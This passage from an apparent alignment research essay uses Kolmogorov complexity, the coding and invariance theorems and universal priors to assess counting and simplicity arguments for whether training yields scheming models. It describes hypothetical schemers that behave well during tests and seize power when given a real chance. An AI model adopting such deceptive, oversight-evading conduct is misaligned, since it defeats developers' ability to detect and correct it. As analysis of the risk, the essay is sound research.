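Hubinger's example assumes that every schemer's goal takes 11,000 bits, although schemers as a class have only 1,000 of those bits in common. The coding theorem can't rule this out directly, because it is about single outputs. It does limit what each member can contribute. An output with a complexity of at least k has a probability of at most 2^(c−k), where c is the theorem's constant, so N such outputs have a total probability of at most

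N × 2^(c−k).

A class of complex outputs can therefore be probable only if it is enormous. If we ignore the world model and search procedure that all the models share, it would take at least 2^(9,500−c) schemers with 11,000-bit goals to be as probable in total as one aligned model with a 1,500-bit goal. The example has 2^10,000 such schemers, so this bound allows them to be more probable in total than the aligned model.

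### A class with no simple member

Some classes have a high total probability only because they have many members. *Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory* (Muchnik, Shen and Vyugin, 2012) gives the example of all n-bit strings with complexity close to n. If n is 1,000 and the class includes every string with a complexity of at least 980, it leaves out fewer than one string in a million. Each string in the class has a program that states the length in 19 bits and then copies the next 1,000 bits from the tape. Together, these programs give the class a probability of about 2^(−19), reduced by a constant factor for the copying instruction. No single member has a probability above 2^(c−980), where c is a constant.

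Unless the constants are very large, this class is far more probable than any single output with a complexity of 500, even though that output has a much shorter program than any member of the class. The question is whether schemers could be such a class.

### Filling the free bits with zeros

In Hubinger's example they can't be, at least on a machine with reasonably small constants. The last 10,000 bits of a schemer's goal can take any values, so one schemer has all zeros there, and a short program can produce it. The program encodes the number 1,000, which takes 19 bits, followed by the shared parts and the first 1,000 bits of the goal. It runs the original machine on these bits and supplies a zero whenever the machine tries to read more. It doesn't have to specify the number of zeros, because the original program marks its own end.

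The instructions for doing this are a fixed prefix of, say, z bits. So the zero-filled schemer's goal takes at most

1,000 + 19 + z bits.

This assumes that the machine can detect where the shared parts end. If it can't, the program has to include one length that covers both the shared parts and the first 1,000 bits of the goal. Even if the shared parts were a trillion bits long, that length would take only 79 bits to encode, instead of 19.

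Every schemer's goal can take 11,000 bits only if z is at least 9,981. The weaker assumption, that the aligned goal is shorter than any schemer's, requires z to be above 481. z depends on the universal machine, but adding zeros to an input is a very simple operation. If z is 50, the zero-filled schemer's goal takes 1,069 bits, 431 fewer than the aligned goal.

The derivation also applies to non-schemers. If 600 of the aligned goal's 1,500 bits can vary, as in the example based on Greenblatt's objection, filling them with zeros gives a non-schemer whose goal takes 900 + 19 + z bits. This goal is 100 bits shorter than the zero-filled schemer's, which matches the factor of 2^100 by which non-schemers outweigh schemers as a class.

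The aligned program also loses its advantage to the zero-filled schemer under Schmidhuber's speed prior, which divides a program's weight by four for each extra bit. The zero-filled schemer has a much shorter program than the others and takes little extra time to run. If we leave out the shared parts and the running time, its weight is 2^(−2,038−2z), compared with 2^(−3,000) for the aligned program. If z is 50, the schemer's weight is 2^862 times the aligned program's.

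### When most settings fail

The all-zero setting may not describe a workable goal. Suppose only one setting in 2^150 does, so that schemers as a class have a weight of 2^(−1,150). If we draw 2^153 settings at random, the chance that none of them works is about e^(−8), or one in 3,000. We can then identify a working setting by its position in the list, which takes 153 bits. The first 1,000 bits of the goal bring the total to 1,153, close to the 1,150 bits that correspond to the class's weight.

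The list is far too long to include in the program, so a short program has to generate it, but any fixed rule for generating a list will miss some sets of working goals. To show that the simplest schemer is nearly as probable as the whole class, one has to show that the rule misses only very unusual sets.

### The Epstein–Levin theorem

Epstein and Levin (2011), in *Sets Have Simple Members*, proved a result of this kind while considering a problem about induction. Observations narrow the truth down to a set of candidates. Under Occam's razor, we choose the simplest candidate, which is also the most probable individually, but the complicated candidates might together be far more probable. They proved that this happens only if the set contains a lot of information about which programs halt. Levin (2014), in *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements*, credits Epstein with the central idea.

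Let D be a finite set, and let m(D) be the sum of m(x) over its members. Let H be the infinite sequence that records, for every program, whether it halts. The information that D has about H is

I(D : H) = K(D) − K(D | H),

which is the number of bits that access to H would save in describing D. The theorem states that some member x of D satisfies

K(x) ≤ −log2 m(D) + I(D : H) + a logarithmic term,

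where the last term grows only with the logarithm of the other two combined. The reverse inequality is easy. Since m(D) includes the probability of every member, no member's complexity can be below −log2 m(D).

Muchnik and colleagues state the theorem for stochastic sets, which are typical draws from some simple probability distribution over sets. Two numbers measure how nearly a set fits this description. The distribution has a complexity of at most α bits, and the set's own description, given the distribution, is at most β bits shorter than its probability would suggest. *Derandomization under Different Resource Constraints* (2022) gives an explicit bound. If s is −log2 m(D), rounded up, then D has a member with

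K(x) < s + α + 2 log2 β + K(s) + 2 log2 K(s) + a constant.

The theorem also holds when the machine receives extra input, so we can supply the shared parts as that input and consider only the goals. Suppose s is 1,000, α is 100 and β is 10. With 19 bits for K(s), the bound is about 1,134 bits plus the constant. If the constant is less than about 366 bits, the simplest schemer's goal would still be shorter than the aligned goal of 1,500 bits.

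*On the Algorithmic Probability of Sets* (Epstein, 2019) shows how much stronger this is than filling bits with zeros. Suppose the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions are fixed and all other questions are left open. Unless the fixed answers contain a lot of information about which programs halt, some program of about 1,000 bits gets all of them right and also answers every other question. A lookup table would need more bits because it would have to identify the 1,000 questions as well as store their answers.

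### The proof as a game

If a program could compute m(x), it could search for one good list in advance. But it can only compute estimates of m(x) that keep rising. *Derandomization under Different Resource Constraints* explains that new sets can therefore become probable after the program has chosen its list, and many of them may contain nothing on the list.

Muchnik and colleagues handle this with a game between Alice and Bob, who both know a simple distribution over finite sets. Alice assigns weights to strings, which represent the rising estimates of m(x). She can raise a weight but never lower it, and the total can't exceed 1. Bob marks strings, and he wants every set whose weight reaches 2^(−s) to contain a marked one. He may give up on some sets if their total probability under the distribution is very small.

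Bob can play randomly. Whenever Alice adds ε to a string's weight, he marks that string with probability g × 2^s × ε, or with certainty if this exceeds 1. By the time a set's weight reaches 2^(−s), the chance that he has marked none of its members is at most e^(−g). Alice has a total weight of 1 to distribute, so Bob marks at most g × 2^s strings on average. If g is 20, the expected combined probability of the sets he misses is about two in a billion, and the factor of 20 adds fewer than five bits to the description of a marked string's position.

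A short program can't contain all of Bob's coin tosses, but it can search until it finds a winning strategy for Bob that uses no coins. The game is finite once Alice's tiniest moves are rounded, and both players can see everything, so one of them must have a strategy that always wins. Alice can't have one, because Bob's coin tosses have some chance of beating any strategy she might use, so Bob must.

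A program can print a simple member of D by playing Bob's strategy against the real estimates of m(x) and stopping at the right marked string. The program must include that string's position, which takes about s bits, and a description of the game. D can't be one of the sets Bob gave up on, because those sets are so improbable that D would then have a shorter description than a typical draw could have.

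The resulting program may be extremely slow. Levin notes that memory-limited versions of such results are usually straightforward, but time-limited versions often aren't, because of one-way functions. The zero-filled schemer avoids this problem, since its program only has to add zeros.

### Could schemers be the exception?

The theorem does not cover the class of complex 1,000-bit strings, because a list of its members would reveal a great deal about which programs halt. With such a list, one could run all programs shorter than 980 bits until they had printed every 1,000-bit string not on the list. Suppose another program was still running then but halted later. Running all the programs for as long as that one takes would be enough to reconstruct the list, and so to print a string with a complexity of at least 980. That program must therefore be almost 980 bits long. So the list reveals which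 programs halt, for all lengths up to about 940 bits minus a constant.

Schemers are unlikely to be a class like this. Suppose a program could examine any model's file and always determine whether the model was a schemer. Given the file size, it could be used to list every schemer of that size. K(D) would then be at most the length of this program plus the bits needed for the file size and a constant, and I(D : H) can't exceed K(D). The program could take trillions of years to run, so it needn't be a practical test for scheming.

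Nobody has written such a program, and a precise definition of scheming might take many thousands of bits. But a long definition need not contain much information about halting. It could be long because it describes human judgements about motives, for example. Levin argues that no natural or artificial process can generate a set with significant information about H, and calls this an informational version of the Church–Turing thesis. The theorem doesn't depend on this claim. If the claim is right, any list of schemers that people or machines could produce would have a simple member, provided the list was probable enough.

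One could still define a large class that has no simple member. In Hubinger's example, one could exclude every schemer whose 10,000 free bits have a program more than 20 bits shorter than the bits themselves. This would remove all the simple schemers, which are fewer than one in a million. But the excluded models would still be schemers, and training could still produce them.

### What counting adds to simplicity

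Apart from such exceptions, the total probability of schemers is at least 2^(−K) and not much greater, where K is the complexity of the simplest schemer. The same is true of aligned models, so counting the programs in each class is nearly equivalent to comparing the simplest schemer with the simplest aligned model.

Carlsmith warns against confusing two kinds of simplicity. "The murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", but only in the trivial sense that it is more probable to begin with. Schemers could be simple as a class in this sense without being simple individually. When probability comes from counting programs, the coding theorem largely rules this out, because if schemers are probable as a class, at least one of them has a short program.

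This strengthens Turner's complaint that Hubinger's argument involved no counting. Without the zero-filled schemer, schemers could win by numbers alone whenever the aligned goal took between 1,000 and 11,000 bits. Including it narrows that range to between 1,000 and 1,019 + z bits. Outside this range, anyone who thinks schemers have more programs must also think the simplest schemer is simpler than the aligned model.

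In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one person objected that Hubinger was probably wrong to estimate the size of a class from its simplest member. Greenblatt replied that this was equivalent to a well-known approximation from algorithmic information theory, but might be too imprecise for real neural networks. The theorem supports the approximation for programs, and the error is small compared with the 500 bits in Hubinger's example. But if the real difference between the goals were only 20 or 30 bits, the error could exceed it, and comparing the simplest members might then lead to the wrong conclusion about which class is larger.

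### The hydrogen prediction

Carlsmith raises a different doubt about simplicity arguments. If training strongly favours simple goals, and the path it takes to reach a model doesn't matter, it should produce a schemer with an extremely simple long-term goal. If the simplest such goal were "maximize hydrogen", training might produce a model with that goal even if the training had been entirely about gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction, and notes that the usual stories about schemers involve goals more closely connected to training, such as getting "gold stuff" over all time.

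Program counting doesn't imply the hydrogen prediction, which depends on training selecting the simplest model. Carlsmith mentions that expectation as one reason to compare the simplest models in each class. The other is that the simplest model may serve only as a way to estimate how much simplicity favours its class, and the theorem supports this use.

Suppose the zero-filled schemer has hydrogen as its goal, and that it has no program shorter than the one derived above. That program has at most about 1/500,000 of the combined weight of the original programs for all the schemers. If coin flips produced a schemer, its goal would probably contain thousands of bits of arbitrary detail. The simplest schemer's weight gives a rough estimate of the class's weight, but that schemer is still an unlikely result.

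This changes if each extra bit reduces a program's probability by more. Under the speed prior, the zero-filled schemer outweighs the original 11,000-bit programs by an enormous factor, so a draw would be much more likely to produce a simple goal. The same would be true if training always picked the single most probable model.

Either way, the goal doesn't have to be the intended one. The commenter who called counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin pointed out that "pick a goal at random" is a short instruction, and that the simplest possible goal, perhaps "the goal is blackness", would also be badly misaligned.

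If goals connected with training were simpler for a model to adopt, hydrogen would lose its advantage over gold, and the hydrogen prediction would no longer follow. But as Carlsmith points out, the intended goal and the goal of getting reward would become simpler too, because they are especially prominent in training.

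## How many bits separate the goals

The 500-bit advantage for schemers in the example based on Hubinger's argument was only an illustration. If comparing the simplest members of each class is a good substitute for counting programs, the outcome depends on how many more bits the aligned model's goal takes. Any estimate has to account for what both models already contain.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes the relevant measure as roughly "description complexity given a good world model". In the notation for side information, this is K(g|w), where g is the goal and w is the world model that both kinds of model share. K(g|w) can be far smaller than K(g). For example, a program that defined honesty from scratch would also have to define people, language and belief, while one that can read the world model only has to specify where honesty is represented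 in it.

### Pointing at a concept

Hubinger calls this kind of specification a pointer. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* illustrates it with a duckling that has no built-in description of its mother and cares about the first thing it sees after hatching. The rule is short because the duckling's surroundings supply the missing description, but the duckling picks the wrong mother if it sees a human first. Similarly, a model could have a pointer to what a certain computer stores, what a certain person says, or what the head of the company says. These usually agree, so a model with the wrong pointer performs worse only where they differ. Hubinger concludes that an accurate pointer is hard to specify.

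The number of bits depends on whether the right concept is already in the world model. If the world model contains a thousand slightly different versions of "what the trainers want", choosing one takes about ten bits. If none of them is right, the goal has to include instructions for constructing one that is. Hubinger and colleagues think "satisfy human preferences" takes many bits to specify even with a perfect world model, because the model needs a rule for getting from basic facts to preferences. A pointer to human preferences would be shorter than the preferences themselves but might still take many bits. A schemer's goal doesn't need those bits, they argue, because the schemer works out at runtime what its overseers will reward.

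Carlsmith suspects that turning an existing concept into a goal takes extremely few extra parameters. He compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese aesthetic that values imperfection and impermanence. Pleasure may be the simpler concept, but once a model has learned both, pursuing wabi-sabi may not take any more parameters than pursuing pleasure. If the goal only has to point to a concept the model already has, the pointer needn't be longer for a more complicated concept.

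### The million-parameter estimate

Carlsmith first estimates the cost of representing a concept from scratch. He takes a model with a trillion parameters and assumes that at most 1% of its capacity goes to concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 of them. That allows each concept at most

10^12 × 0.01 / 10,000 = 10^6 parameters.

If the simplest schemer's goal took one parameter, and an aligned model needed a separate copy of the concept of honesty, the schemer would save 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the model. Carlsmith considers this estimate conservative and mentions that Webster's unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words. With that many concepts, the limit would be 20,000 parameters each.

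The division assumes that each concept has its own parameters. If concepts share parameters, a single concept could involve more than a million, although adding it to a model that already has the others might require very few extra parameters.

An aligned model doesn't need more bits than a schemer to represent concepts like honesty and reward. As Carlsmith points out, nobody thinks a schemer can do without these concepts, and a model that is playing along with its training particularly needs them.

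### The 50-bit estimate

The second estimate covers only the pointer. If the world model contains 2^50 concepts (about 10^15) that could become goals, giving each its own 50-bit number is enough to tell them apart, so the average pointer needs at most 50 bits. Carlsmith assumes that the model's encoding is reasonably efficient by this standard, that each bit takes one parameter, and that the simplest non-schemer goal with maximum reward has a pointer of roughly average length. Even if the simplest schemer's pointer took no bits, the non-schemer would need only 50 extra parameters, which Carlsmith calls one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model's capacity.

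The gap could easily be smaller. Carlsmith also imagines the concepts as entries in a database, with the intended goal at location 12,634, reward in the current episode at location 35,364, and some goals that would lead to scheming among the first 100 entries. In binary, the location of the intended goal takes 14 bits, that of reward takes 16, and that of one of these scheming goals takes at most 7. The schemer's pointer is therefore at least 7 bits shorter than the aligned model's. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best form of the simplicity argument for scheming, at least if one ignores training's path. Many more entries can motivate a schemer, so training has a better chance of finding one that is easy to point at. But he doesn't want to rely on the database picture itself.

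The 50-bit limit could also be too low, because it assumes the intended goal is a single concept. A goal built from ten concepts with pointers of average length would take about 500 bits, plus instructions for combining them. If Hubinger and colleagues are right that human preferences have to be computed from more basic facts, the intended goal may be built this way. Carlsmith expects the details of his estimate to get tricky.

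If schemers' goals are 50 bits simpler than aligned models' goals, that advantage disappears once schemers need 50 bits of machinery that aligned models don't. An advantage of 500 bits would be much harder to cancel.

### What a bit is worth

Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability. Carlsmith's 50 parameters are a tiny part of the model, but counted as 50 bits, they make the simplest schemer up to 2^50 (about 10^15) times as probable as the simplest non-schemer.

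| Gap between the goals | Share of a trillion parameters, at one per bit | Odds if each bit halves the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 in a trillion | 2 to 1 |
| 7 bits | 1 in 140 billion | 128 to 1 |
| 20 bits | 1 in 50 billion | about a million to 1 |
| 50 bits | 1 in 20 billion | about 10^15 to 1 |

Both calculations are correct. Suppose each of the trillion parameters is a single bit. A goal that fixes 50 of them leaves 999,999,999,950 free, which is nearly all of them. But each fixed bit halves the number of ways to set the whole network, so fixing 50 divides that number by 2^50, however large the network is. The relevant quantity is the share of capacity if simplicity helps by leaving room for other things, and the number of settings if training resembles a random draw.

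Carlsmith finds the capacity explanation the most compelling. Parameters that a goal doesn't use can raise the model's score in other ways, so SGD would tend to favor a goal that uses fewer. Fifty more parameters would hardly improve a model with a trillion, so the gap is negligible on this view. It could still matter if training reliably found the highest-scoring model, however small its lead.

Hubinger gives each bit far more influence. Carlsmith understands him to be imagining that SGD selects models with probability proportional to their simplicity, and says in a note that he won't take this assumption for granted. One of the two scenarios in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* goes further by assuming that the path of training hardly matters and that training always finds the simplest model that fits the data. A single bit could then decide which model training finds. Hubinger leaned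 slightly towards this scenario at the time of the talk, but considered both plausible.

Many positions between these views are possible. If each extra bit lowered a model's probability by 1%, a gap of 50 bits would give odds of only about 1.65 to 1. If each bit lowered it by 10%, the odds would be nearly 200 to 1. Neither Carlsmith nor Hubinger gives a measurement of the rate, and without one, an estimate of the gap in bits is little help in judging how likely scheming is.

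The rate might also be different for goals than for the rest of a model. One possible reason SGD favours simplicity, and works so well, is that patterns in the real world tend to be simple. Carlsmith notes that this explanation doesn't carry over easily to goals because, leaving aside some forms of moral realism, there is no true goal for the model to discover. He compares SGD favouring simple goals to a person who thinks there are no moral facts but prefers a simple morality anyway. The preference could still come from the tendency of randomly chosen parameters to produce simple functions even before training. Carlsmith mentions evidence for this tendency but hasn't investigated it in depth.

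### When the intended goal is simple

The intended goal may be simple. Carlsmith points out that it could be something like getting gold coins in the current episode. A schemer that wanted gold coins over all time would then need much the same pointer, with a different time limit.

Hubinger and colleagues make a similar argument about pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Nearly all the difficulty of this task lies in modelling the world. The rest is the instruction to minimise cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. They think this instruction is almost trivial to encode, with a complexity "competitive with the simplest possible long-term goals". If so, the gap between the goals is close to zero, and schemers have little or no advantage even if each extra bit halves a goal's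 probability.

Hubinger and colleagues note, however, that a predictor also needs a rule for which data it is predicting, which they call its camera. The rule might pick out whatever appeared on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. How people collected the training data is just another fact about the world, but the rule also has to cover unfamiliar situations, such as one where no humans are left to collect data. A schemer can work out how to handle these cases while it runs, but it also needs a camera to track whatever it values, such as the number of paperclips. They therefore expect the outcome to depend on which camera is more complex, and suggest making data collection as straightforward as possible.

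A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* called the claim about prediction "very wrong", because simplicity has to be relative to the model's own world model, which training shapes. For a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, something very close to reward could be as simple as prediction is for a language model. Carlsmith is also unsure why prediction error should be much simpler than reward. The commenter added that, taken naively, the argument implies that the way training data is collected matters enormously. By that reasoning, training on every page linked from Reddit with more than three upvotes would make scheming considerably less likely than training on the messy mixtures AI companies actually use. The commenter found this implausible, because a model wouldn't reason explicitly about such details when training had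 effectively built them into a huge number of places.

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger had partly answered the point about reward. "Reward" could refer to the value of a mathematical function or to the state of some transistors, and he expects reward to be complex to specify in terms of the model's environment. That is a reason to doubt that the pointer to reward is very short.

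If the commenter is right, schemers don't regain their advantage, because a model that values reward for its own sake would also have a short goal. Such a model is neither a schemer nor aligned, so its short goal would make scheming less likely without making alignment more likely.

The argument about prediction also applies only to pre-training. Hubinger guessed in the talk that pre-trained language models wouldn't be deceptive, but warned that later training for something like human approval could make the goal complex again.

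### Simplicity and probability

Carlsmith uses "trivial simplicity" for cases where calling something simple only means that it was probable to begin with. For example, suppose all 2^50 pointers are 50 bits long, one in eight leads to scheming, and only one points to the intended goal. If training picks a pointer at random, it produces a schemer with probability 1/8 and the aligned model with probability 2^(−50), even though no schemer's pointer is shorter than the aligned model's.

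If training picks pointers at random, schemers have a probability of 1/8 and so take only 3 bits to specify, because −log2(1/8) = 3. This figure depends on the assumption of random picking, so it can't be a reason to believe that schemers are probable.

Carlsmith suspects that some people who call schemers' goals simple have something like this in mind. He compares it to calling a gas simpler when it is spread evenly through a box than when it is all in one corner, because the even arrangement typically takes less work to produce. Similarly, SGD might need less work to reach some schemer than to reach an aligned model. If that is because schemers are more common, the simplicity argument only restates the counting argument.

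A substantive simplicity argument needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on how probable each model is, such as the number of parameters a goal uses. It must then show that, by this measure, some schemer's goal is simpler and training favours simpler models. Occam's razor, the principle that hypotheses that are simpler by an independent standard are more likely to be true, is substantive in this sense.

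Belrose and Pope doubt that the argument for scheming meets this standard. If "simple" means having a short description in a language chosen so that likely hypotheses have short descriptions, then "simple" is just another word for "likely". In that case, we couldn't use our intuitions about which goals sound simple to predict what training will produce. One could appeal instead to the observed biases of neural network training, but they think the current evidence about those biases counts against scheming.

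Program complexity avoids part of this objection because it is defined only by program length. But the coding theorem relates it to probability only for programs generated by coin flips, not for those found by SGD. A 50-bit difference is also small enough that switching to another universal machine could remove it.

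## How the result depends on the universal machine

A 50-bit gap between a schemer's goal and an aligned model's goal is specific to one universal machine, because the same goals have programs of different lengths on another machine. The invariance theorem limits how much the lengths can change. In most uses of the theory, this is a good reason to ignore the choice of machine, but not when the two models behave identically in training and differ by only a few dozen bits.

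### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be universal machines. U can run any of V's programs after reading a fixed prefix, or translator, of c bits. If p is V's shortest program for x, the translator followed by p makes U output x. So for every x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The translator works for all of V's other programs for x too. Each becomes a program for U that is c bits longer and has a weight 2^c times smaller, and different programs stay different. Adding up the weights gives

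m_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) m_V(x).

A translator of d bits in the other direction gives the same inequalities with U and V exchanged. So K_U(x) lies between K_V(x) − d and K_V(x) + c, and m_U(x) lies between m_V(x)/2^c and 2^d · m_V(x). *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) describes the resulting common practice of leaving the machine out of the notation and speaking of "the" complexity of a string.

Changing the universal machine can shift a comparison between two outputs by up to c + d bits, because one output's shortest program may get c bits longer while the other's gets d bits shorter. If each translator is 400 bits long, schemers could have a 500-bit advantage on one machine while aligned models have a 300-bit advantage on the other.

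Changing the machine does no harm when the gap between two strings' complexities is much larger than the translators. A million zeros have a program of perhaps 200 bits, a typical record of a million coin flips needs about a million, and translators of a few hundred bits can't reverse that order. Bédard says that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for strings that are long enough. A trained model's file is certainly long, but the dispute is about the difference between two files' complexities. In Hubinger's example, the world model and search procedure, which account for most of the length, are the same in both files. Making the models a thousand times larger wouldn't make the constant any smaller relative to that difference.

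### Rigged machines

Translators can be as long as anyone likes, because a universal machine can have anything built into it. Müller gives an example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. Someone tosses a coin a million times, records the results, and builds a new machine around an ordinary universal one. If the first bit on the tape is 0, the new machine prints the record and halts. If the first bit is 1, it runs the rest of the tape as the ordinary machine would. The new machine is universal, since any ordinary program works on it with a 1 in front. But the record has a one-bit program on the new machine, so its algorithmic probability there is more than 1/2, compared with about 2^(−1,000,000) on the ordinary machine.

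The same construction works with a trained model. If the machine prints a particular schemer's file when it reads a 0, that schemer has a one-bit program and more than half of the total probability. If the built-in file is an aligned model's instead, the aligned model has the one-bit program and most of the probability. Both machines are universal, so the coding theorem holds on each. An ordinary machine can simulate either one only with a translator that contains the built-in file, so the constant is about as large as the complexity of the whole model.

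Rigging the machine is far easier if it receives the world model and search procedure as side information, because the rigging then only has to favour a goal. In Hubinger's example, the aligned goal takes 1,500 bits, while every schemer's goal starts with the same 1,000 bits, followed by 10,000 bits that can take any value. One machine could reserve an initial 0 for schemers and then read the 10,000 free bits, and another could reserve 0 for the aligned goal.

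| Machine | Bits fixed by the aligned goal | Bits fixed by all schemers' goals | More probable class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,500 | 1,000 | Schemers, by 2^500 |
| 0 reserved for schemers | 1,501 | 1 | Schemers, by 2^1,500 |
| 0 reserved for the aligned goal | 1 | 1,001 | Aligned model, by 2^1,000 |

The ordinary machine needs a translator of about 1,500 bits plus some instructions to imitate the machine that favours the aligned goal, and one of about 1,000 bits plus some instructions to imitate the machine that favours schemers.

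A milder version of these seemingly rigged machines is quite respectable. Suppose a machine reserves a leading 0 for a dictionary and reads the next 19 bits as the number of an entry. It then has 20-bit programs for 524,288 concepts, and every other program gets just one bit longer. If the dictionary includes both honesty and paperclips, neither has an advantage as a goal. If it includes paperclips but not the intended goal, the schemer that wants paperclips has a large advantage. Programming languages with big standard libraries work more or less like this.

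How much freedom is there in general? Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, give a precise answer. An assignment of whole-number lengths to outputs is the program complexity on some universal machine if

- a program can approximate the lengths from above,
- the weights 2^(−length) add up to at most 1, and
- no length exceeds the output's ordinary program complexity by more than some constant.

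There are only finitely many files of up to a trillion bits, so we can assign them any program lengths we like without violating the last condition, because the largest excess will serve as the constant. If their weights add up to at most 1/2, and every longer output gets its ordinary complexity plus one bit, the other two conditions hold as well. The invariance theorem therefore doesn't exclude any ranking of the models that fit in a trillion bits, since some universal machine produces each one.

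### Why training data do not remove the constant

When Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence, the choice of machine matters less as more data come in. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence of bits is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine changes this limit only by a constant.

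Bayes's rule shows how data can outweigh a bad choice of machine. Suppose one hypothesis predicts every bit of a sequence correctly and with certainty, while its rival gives each bit a probability of 1/2. A badly chosen machine gives the rival prior odds of 2^500 to 1. Each new bit halves those odds, so the hypotheses are equally probable after 500 bits, and the correct one is about a million times as probable after 520. A machine that favored the rival more strongly would delay this result but not prevent it.

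A schemer and an aligned model that behave identically in training give every training example the same probability, so each example multiplies the odds between them by 1, no matter how many there are. If we treat training as drawing programs at random and discarding those that don't fit the data, the odds after training equal the odds before it and still include the whole machine constant. A universal machine that favours either schemers or aligned models by a factor of 2^50 before training still favours them by that factor afterwards.

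This depends on the agreement being exact. Suppose a schemer's extra reasoning makes it perform very slightly worse, so that each example multiplies its odds by 0.999999. About 35 million examples would then cancel an advantage of 50 bits, and about 590 million would cancel 850 bits. Large training runs include far more examples than that. Small but consistent differences in performance could therefore determine the result whichever machine is used, though nobody knows whether capable schemers would have any.

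The limit on wrong predictions doesn't help with what happens after training, either. It applies to the number of mistakes, regardless of how much harm each one does. A predictor that predicted a model would be aligned might have made only one mistake when the model seized power at its first real opportunity.

Leike and Hutter found a close parallel in the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior to predict its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. They start from any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, and construct an environment that behaves exactly as the agent's ordinary prior predicts as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever if the agent departs from it. They build a prior that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2.

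If ε is 0.01, the agent begins about 99% confident that it is in the threatening environment. Nothing it sees while obeying can change this confidence, because both hypotheses predict the same observations. On a scale where the maximum value is 1, the agent expects less than 0.01 from disobeying, so it keeps obeying as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They also show that, for a suitable universal prior, any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores as close as one likes to the maximum on a well-known formal measure of intelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

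Leike and Hutter suggest forcing the agent to explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions one way to do this, Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts for a while as if one randomly drawn hypothesis were true. Exploration helps the agent tell the hypotheses apart because it produces observations on which they disagree. For a trained model, the equivalent would be a situation in which a schemer acts differently from an aligned model. But a schemer behaves well whenever it suspects a test, so the most informative experiment would be a real chance to take power, which developers want to avoid giving it. Leike and Hutter note a similar problem for their agents, since exploring enough to guarantee good results can require actions that the agent itself expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

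### Convergence and computability

Any two universal priors almost surely come to agree as data accumulate, which is the standard reply to the objection that Solomonoff's probabilities depend on the machine. The probabilities are also impossible to compute, and the standard reply to that objection is that one can use computable approximations instead. Each reply is correct, but one can't give both, because two computable approximations need not come to agree.

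Two computable priors can keep disagreeing about the next bit however long the sequence gets. Take any computable predictor and consider the sequence whose next bit is always the one to which it assigns the lower probability, or 0 in a tie. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor, so another computable predictor can assign each next bit a probability of 1, while the original always assigns it at most 1/2. Universal priors avoid this because each gives every outcome at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other does, just as m_U(x) is at least 2^(−c) m_V(x).

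Training runs on real computers, so any simplicity prior that describes it accurately must be computable, at least in principle. The convergence theorem for universal priors doesn't apply to such a prior. So even if training data did distinguish schemers from aligned models, we couldn't assume that every reasonable description of training would eventually lead to the same conclusion.

### How large the constant is

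Kolmogorov doubted in 1965 that anyone could choose a machine non-arbitrarily. But he expected the complexities given by reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which is precise enough for measuring the complexity of *War and Peace*. Levin, whom Bauwens and colleagues quote, wanted a smaller difference, because complexity often appears in an exponent, where an uncertainty of more than a few tens of bits is unacceptable. He proposed a specific machine and thought that some version of it might come within several tens of bits of other natural choices. Bauwens and colleagues know of no later work that used it.

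John Tromp designed a universal machine based on combinatory logic, a minimal programming language that builds everything from a few basic operations. Its universal program, which can run any other program in the language, is 425 bits long. Tromp also calculated the constant in a standard theorem, which says that the complexity of a pair of outputs x and y is at most the complexity of x, plus the complexity of y given a shortest program for x, plus a constant. On his machine, the theorem holds with a constant of 1,876 bits.

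Bauwens and colleagues make a rougher estimate for practical languages. When home computers had 32 kilobytes of memory, an interpreter for a language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes. This suggests constants between 10,000 and 100,000 bits.

Carlsmith estimated the gap between the goals at no more than 50 bits. Tromp's universal program is more than 400 bits long, even though its language was designed to be tiny. If translators between two such languages took 425 bits each, changing languages could shift the gap by up to 850 bits, enough to reverse even the 500-bit lead in Hubinger's example. In terms of odds, 50 bits is a factor of about 10^15, and 425 bits is a factor of about 10^128.

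A translator's length is only an upper limit on how much two machines differ, though. Two machines can have long translators and still differ by only a few bits on the outputs we care about. The side information may also shorten the translator. A world model that includes a working knowledge of Python already contains most of what a Python interpreter needs, so a translator might only have to point to it. The real difference between sensible machines may therefore be small, but neither point shows that it is below 50 bits.

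The constants of 5, 20 or 30 bits in the earlier calculations are fine for showing how the coding theorem works, but they are probably too small for a machine that nobody has designed for the purpose. The theorem's decoder has to run every program of the universal machine. Written for Tromp's machine in the obvious way, it would include the 425-bit universal program and a good deal of bookkeeping.

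Carlsmith notes that people often ignore the choice of machine because it adds only a constant, but he is unsure when such constants matter, or whether they matter for scheming. He suspects that many discussions tacitly assume what he calls simplicity realism, the view that simplicity is an objective property that different measures all track imperfectly. He has the impression that the measures often agree, but he points out that this could have many explanations and prefers not to assume simplicity realism.

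### The search for a natural machine

The constant would stop being a problem if one machine were the natural choice. One idea is to allow only machines that have a short translator to and from some reference machine, which would exclude any machine with a large file built in. Leike and Hutter object that this moves the choice to the reference machine.

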